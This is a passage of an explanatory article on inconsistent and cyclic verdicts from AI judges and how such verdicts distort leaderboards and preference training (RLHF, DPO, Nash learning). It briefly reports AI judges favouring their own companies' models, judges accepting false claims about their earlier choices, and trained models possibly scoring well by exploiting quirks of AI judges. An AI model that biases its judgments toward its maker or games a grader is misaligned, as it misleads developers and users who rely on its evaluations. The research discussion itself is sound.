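| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8 because they expected errors on single contests to cancel out in a ranking, but the median was 0.67. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result, but the median of the other four was still only 0.78.

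Judges differed partly in which companies' models they favoured. Compared with human voters, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own companies' models, Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models, and Haiku marked Anthropic's models down. Claude Opus 4 ranked seventh of the nine models in human votes but fourth with the Opus and Sonnet judges. A consistent preference of this kind moves a model up the ranking without creating cycles.

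Checking a result with a judge from another company helped only when one of the two was unreliable. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong, so the check caught no errors. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's errors, but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. An evaluator without human votes could not tell which case applied. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) instead fits one ranking to the verdicts of 20 judges while allowing for systematic differences between them. In Han and Kim's study, a simple majority of the five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than those of the best single judges.

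Nine models are too few for precise conclusions, and random errors at each judge's observed rate could also have produced its tau. The human votes show what visitors to one website preferred, so judges that disagreed with them were not necessarily wrong about quality. Larger models may, for example, give more weight to correctness than to presentation.

Collecting more verdicts did not solve the problem. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts per pair were enough to reliably find the winner that human voters chose on 22 of the 23 pairs, and it often took more human votes than that to do the same. Even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet failed to do so on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. Han and Kim suggest collecting a small set of human votes instead, to find out which judge agrees with people on the task at hand.

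## What do inconsistent judgments do to models trained on them?

The damage that contradictory verdicts do to a model trained on them depends on how the training method handles the contradictions. To fix it, the developer has to train the model again, whereas an evaluator can recalculate a leaderboard with a different method.

### From verdicts to rewards

In the usual form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first fits a reward model *r* to pairs of chosen and rejected answers by minimising

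loss = − sum of log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, 1/(1 + exp(−t)). As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, minimising this loss is the same as fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts. The loss is the same whether people or an AI judge chose the answers.

The developer then trains the language model to write answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If τ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result is

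new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp( r/τ )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this formula to express an answer's reward as τ × log(new probability / old probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Subtracting one reward from another removes the constant, so the developer can write the loss in terms of the language model's own probabilities and skip the reward model. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that DPO's loss still comes from the Bradley–Terry model. DPO and reward-model training both give each answer one score, so neither can represent a cycle.

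### Fitting rewards to a cycle

Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90 per cent of the time. If the training data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best-fitting reward model gives A, B and C the same reward. It then predicts a 50 per cent chance of either answer winning in every pair, and training on its rewards leaves the relative probabilities of the three answers unchanged.

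If the data contain only A–B and B–C comparisons, the fitted odds are 9 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C. Multiplying them gives odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, so the reward model predicts that A beats C 98.8 per cent of the time, although the judge actually prefers C 90 per cent of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses a similar cycle to show that the winner depends on which pair is missing. A wins if A–C is left out, B wins if A–B is left out, and C wins if B–C is left out.

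This can happen even when the data includes every pair. In the table, A–B and B–C comparisons are equally common, and only the number of A–C comparisons changes.

| A–C comparisons per A–B comparison | Order of rewards | Predicted chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | A, B, C | 95% |
| 0.5 | A, B, C | 70% |
| 1 | all equal | 50% |
| 2 | C, B, A | 34% |

Training can magnify these differences. If A and C start out equally likely and the data don't include a direct comparison between them, the ideal trained model writes A 81 times as often as C when τ is 1, and 6,561 times as often when τ is 0.5.

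The mix of answers matters even if the developer pairs them at random. Halpern and colleagues give a theorem for the case where both answers in each pair come independently from the same source and the reward model can assign any reward to each answer. The fitted rewards then rank the answers by Borda score, which here means the chance of beating a random answer from that source. Suppose the source writes C half the time, perhaps in two slightly different wordings, and A and B a quarter of the time each. Counting a comparison between identical answers as half a win, B scores 60 per cent, C 50 and A 40. B comes first because it beats C, the most common answer. If the developer then collects fresh answers from the trained model and fits new rewards, B will be common and A will come first. Further rounds could keep changing which answer comes first, following the cycle.

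Many datasets have only one pair per prompt, so no three verdicts on the same prompt can contradict each other, but a judge's preferences between styles of answer can still conflict across prompts. A judge might prefer concise answers to detailed ones on one prompt, detailed to friendly on another, and friendly to concise on a third. A reward model that scores each style consistently across prompts cannot match all three verdicts.

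Halpern and colleagues also note that developers often keep only the majority verdict on each pair. The fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ignores how strong each preference is. Running a judge at temperature zero can have the same effect.

### Four answers in one prompt

When a judge scores several answers in one prompt, each answer can influence the others' scores, and so directly affect the training data. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used this format. It collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then saw the instruction with all four answers and scored each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To train a reward model, *UltraFeedback* averaged each answer's four scores and used the averages to form 340,025 comparison pairs. This is 89 per cent of the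 possible pairs, and the rest were presumably ties.

Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score the four answers to each prompt together so that it would apply the same standard to all of them. Pairs made from these scores cannot form a cycle within a prompt, but each score may depend on the other three answers. Suppose GPT-4 would score A and B equally on their own, but gives B a higher score when a worse version of B is scored alongside them. The dataset would contain the pair "B over A", with no sign that a third answer caused it. The loss function also required a larger difference in reward when GPT-4's scores were further apart, so the third answer could affect the strength of the preference as well as its direction.

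Some evidence suggests that scoring the answers together helped. GPT-4 also gave each answer an overall score in a separate call. A reward model trained on the joint scores predicted human preferences correctly 71.0 per cent of the time, averaged over four datasets, compared with 69.9 per cent for one trained on the overall scores. But the joint scores also covered four separate criteria, which may explain the improvement instead. UltraFeedback also had a scoring bug, and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. To isolate the effect of the other answers, researchers would need to score the same answers again next to different ones. The question still matters because a version of UltraFeedback with one pair per prompt is widely used in DPO-style training, according to *Helpful or Safe?* (2026).

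### Filtering out cycles

A developer could remove contradictory verdicts before training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ELSPR* with training data for AI judges. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare 14 models' answers to AlpacaEval's questions, showing it each pair in both orders. For each question, they drew an arrow from the loser of each pair to the winner, or arrows in both directions if the verdict changed with the order. They then looked for groups in which you can get from any answer to any other by following the arrows; every cycle lies inside such a group.

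Within each group, the method ranks the answers by their number of incoming arrows, allowing ties. It then deletes every verdict that conflicts with this ranking. This removed about a fifth of the data.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the full data, on the filtered data and on a random 80 per cent of the full data. They tested the resulting judges on answers from seven other models. The table shows the share of answers that belonged to a contradictory group, averaged over five sets of questions.

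| Judge | Answers in contradictory groups |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max, which supplied the verdicts | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 81.5% |
| Trained on all verdicts | 59.9% |
| Trained on a random 80% | 60.1% |
| Trained on filtered verdicts | 46.7% |

Filtering the verdicts clearly made the trained judge more coherent. But even training on the unfiltered verdicts, including the contradictory ones, made the small model more coherent than it was before.

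These percentages are far higher than the cycle rates in other studies because they count answers instead of triples. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently except that it prefers the last to the first, all seven belong to one contradictory group, although only 5 of the 35 triples are cycles. Position bias can also create a contradictory group without any strict cycle because of the two-way arrows.

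Position bias may explain much of the benefit of filtering too. When Qwen2.5-Max changed its choice with the order of the responses, the repaired ranking could agree with at most one of the two verdicts, so the filter deleted at least one of them. Random deletion is not a sufficient control for this. A better control would delete only the verdicts that changed with the order and leave the remaining cycles in place.

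Average agreement with human raters rose only slightly, from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent on about 650 questions, which could be chance. The experiment trained judges, so it does not show how cycles affect models that write answers.

### Reward models and swapped labels

Wu's study, from March 2026, tested what happens to reward models when some of their training labels are wrong. It began with choice blindness, the finding in psychology that people often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the option they chose for another. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they noticed 9 per cent of these swaps. Wu also told 15 AI judges that they had picked the other answer. Nine accepted this at most 1.5 per cent of the time, and the other six between 4.1 and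 33.0 per cent. Judges sometimes relied on their own written reasons to detect the swap. When DeepSeek-R1 gave its first verdict without reasons, the share of swaps it accepted rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

In the main training experiment, Wu reversed up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and trained two reward models on the result. Reversing a random fraction *ε* of the labels turns a choice probability *p* into

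p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If random errors reverse 30 per cent of the labels, an answer's probability of winning falls from 0.90 to 0.66. That answer is still more likely to win, but its log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.66. Random errors should therefore shrink the differences between rewards long before they change the order of the answers.

The results fit this pattern. For DeBERTa, a small model, the average difference in reward halved when 16 per cent of the labels were wrong; for the larger Gemma 2 2B, it halved at 33 per cent. But accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

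The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest differences in reward nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest differences left most of it intact. This does not necessarily contradict the finding in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking, because Wu reversed every label in the selected group, whereas a judge that guesses on close pairs gets about half of them right.

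Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half of the training labels were reversed, the chosen answers were no better than answers picked at random, even though the reward model scored its choices higher as the number of candidates grew. Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, not with human raters.

Randomly swapping labels is a poor way to simulate cycles, because it pulls every probability towards one half without changing which answer in each pair the majority prefers. Neither Wu nor Yu and colleagues varied the rate of cycles while holding everything else fixed.

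An experiment could come close to isolating the effect of inconsistency by using three answers whose true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C. Reversing only the verdict on A and C creates a cycle, while reversing only the verdict on A and B gives the consistent but wrong order B, A, C. Both sets of labels have one error in three. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that a reward model trained on the cycle would score the three answers equally, while one trained on the consistent order would score B highest and C lowest. The comparison would be imperfect because preferring the worst answer to the best is a bigger mistake than swapping the top two.

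### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues avoid single scores altogether. They train a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that the first is preferred. An AI judge can serve as its starting point. They then treat training as a game in which two players each choose a language model. Both models answer the prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that the preference model favours its answer. The goal is the language model π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

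π\* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

This solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Because the game is symmetric, π\* wins at least half the time on average against any other model.

When every probability in the cycle is 0.9, the equilibrium is to write A, B and C each a third of the time. A model that always wrote A would win only 10 per cent of the time against one that always wrote C. The equal mixture wins exactly half the time against any opponent that writes only these three answers.

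When preferences form an uneven cycle, Nash learning and Bradley–Terry rewards can favour different answers. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent, and C beats A 60 per cent. Bradley–Terry rewards fitted to equal numbers of comparisons would favour A, which wins 65 per cent of its comparisons on average, against 50 for C and 35 for B. Nash learning would favour C. In a three-way cycle, it gives each answer a share proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins above one half are 0.4 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C, and 0.1 for C over A, so C gets two thirds and A and B each get one sixth. A is rare because C beats it, and B, the only answer that beats C, is rare because it loses so heavily to A.

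In practice, the game includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which guarantees a single equilibrium. At each step of the main algorithm, the current model writes one answer, and a blend of the current and starting models writes another. The preference model compares the two, and its estimate is the reward for the first answer.

Pásztor and colleagues compared Nash learning with RLHF on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The preference model favoured the Nash-trained model's answers 60.7 per cent of the time, but it had also guided the Nash training, so the result does not show that people would prefer those answers.

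### Separating order from cycles

A preference model that reads two answers together needs a separate call for every pair. A general preference model reads each answer once and represents it as a list of numbers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, explain how it combines two of these lists into log-odds that change sign when the answers swap places. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and

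log-odds of i over j = λ × sin( angle of j − angle of i )

where λ sets the strength of the preferences. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each beats the next by the same amount. Setting λ to 2.54 gives the cycle with every probability at 0.9.

On a circle, an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it. The three answers in a cycle never fit inside half a circle, so no fourth answer can beat all of them. Longer lists of numbers allow such an answer for some cycles. But Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length, there is a cycle for which no answer can beat every member.

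Their own model adds an ordinary score to each answer:

log-odds of i over j = r(i) − r(j) + cyclic part

In the uneven cycle above, each answer's score is its average log-odds against all three answers, with the comparison against itself counted as zero. The cyclic part is what remains of the log-odds after subtracting the differences between scores.

| Pair | Judge's log-odds | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
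|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| B over C | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| C over A | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |

The scores rank the answers in the order A, C, B, and the cyclic part has the same strength on every pair. If every probability in the cycle is 0.9, the scores are all equal and the whole preference is cyclic.

Huang and colleagues first tested the combined model on artificial preferences over UltraFeedback answers, in which three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. It learned this pattern faster and more accurately than a general preference model. They then trained three kinds of model on real preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four answers.

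| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best general preference model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

These gains of about one percentage point are weak evidence that it helps to model cycles. Removing one component in the ablation tests changed the average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so small design choices had effects of about the same size. Huang and colleagues emphasise the improvement on questions with several equally good answers, but the reported percentages imply that the test has 102 such questions and that the combined model did better than the best alternative on only one for each base model.

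The separation between the cyclic part and the ordinary ranking was also incomplete. The theory requires the lists of numbers behind the cyclic part to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51, so its cyclic part may have captured some of the ordinary ranking.

Huang and colleagues saw larger gains when they used the preference models to train language models. They used only the ordinary scores in the first round, then added the cyclic part with a weight of 0.29 in the second round and 0.42 in the third. With preference models based on Gemma 2B, this method reached a final win rate of 46.8 per cent on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.9 for Bradley–Terry rewards and 42.1 for a general preference model. That result reflects both the new preference model and the new training schedule. GPT models also graded the answers, so some of the gain could come from appealing to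 quirks of AI judges.

### What each objective guarantees

The survey by Halpern and colleagues compares RLHF with Nash learning using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares them on further conditions. The table assumes complete preference data, scores that can vary freely for every answer, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

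| Situation | RLHF with Bradley–Terry rewards | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| One answer beats every other more than half the time | May choose a different answer | Always chooses that answer |
| Majority preferences form a cycle with no overall winner | Chooses the highest Borda score | Mixes several answers |
| Everyone prefers A to B | Favours A over B | Favours A over B |
| Some annotators rank an answer higher than before | Its probability cannot fall | Its probability can fall |
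| An exact copy of one answer joins the set | The order of the others can change | The shares of the others stay the same |

Near-copies can still affect Nash learning, however similar they are to the original. Real reward models also cannot score each answer freely, because they have to generalise to unseen answers. The survey describes a case in which every annotator prefers A to B, but a linear reward model ranks B above A.

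Neither method produces answers in proportion to how many people prefer each one. Kim and colleagues point out that if 51 per cent of people prefer A and 49 per cent prefer B, both methods choose A every time. Nash learning mixes answers when the group's preferences form a cycle, but disagreement alone does not make it do so.

Halpern and colleagues also report how much benefit each method can lose in the worst case. They assume that each annotator gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer and chooses between answers according to a Bradley–Terry model, in which a parameter η measures how sharply choices respond to differences in benefit. They measure the loss as distortion, which is the highest achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the method's choice. When η is large, the worst-case distortion of Nash learning is about η/2, the best possible if each annotator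 makes one comparison. For RLHF, it is at least about η and could grow as fast as η².

### Preserving the judge's errors

These guarantees are useful only if the preferences are worth following. A cycle among human annotators can reflect a real disagreement, and mixing answers avoids settling it arbitrarily. An AI judge's cycle could reflect a similar disagreement if the judge switches between several internal rankings that each represent reasonable values. Nash learning would then respond to the conflict between those rankings, while the Bradley–Terry reward would depend on which pairs the developer happened to sample.

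Nash learning also has an advantage when there is no cycle. As on a leaderboard, easy wins over weak answers can give one answer a higher Bradley–Terry score than another that beats it directly. Those wins matter little if the trained model rarely writes the weak answers. Nash learning instead picks the answer that beats every other, if there is one.

But if the cycle is a mistake, Nash learning can give a bad answer a high probability. Suppose a judge compares ten answers and picks the better one 90 per cent of the time, except that it picks the worst over the best 90 per cent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry rewards, the best and second-best answers tie for the highest reward, and the two worst tie for the lowest. The Nash equilibrium gives the best, second-best and worst answers a probability of one third each. The worst is included only because it beats the best, and the second-best is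 included because it beats the worst.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model would reduce this effect, and a preference model trained on many prompts might not reproduce an isolated mistake. It could still learn a mistake that the judge makes regularly, such as preferring a long, weak answer to a short, excellent one. More calls to the judge would only strengthen that preference in the model.

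Pásztor and colleagues' own method has the same problem in another form. One model writes an answer, and a second model tries to write one that the judge prefers. In the cycle where every probability is 0.9, the second model replaces A with C, C with B, and B with A. The researchers consider this useful when the cycle comes from people with different tastes, because three attempts will include each person's favourite. If the cycle comes from a judge's error, the judge prefers each replacement to the answer before it, but after three replacements the user has the original answer again.

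After separating the scores from the cyclic part, a developer can keep the cyclic part or set it to zero, which leaves an ordinary ranking. The separation does not show whether a cycle was a mistake, because a real conflict and a consistent error can produce the same verdicts. To check, the developer could ask people to compare the answers in a sample of the judge's cycles. If most of them agree on one order, the cyclic part is probably an error that the model should not learn.
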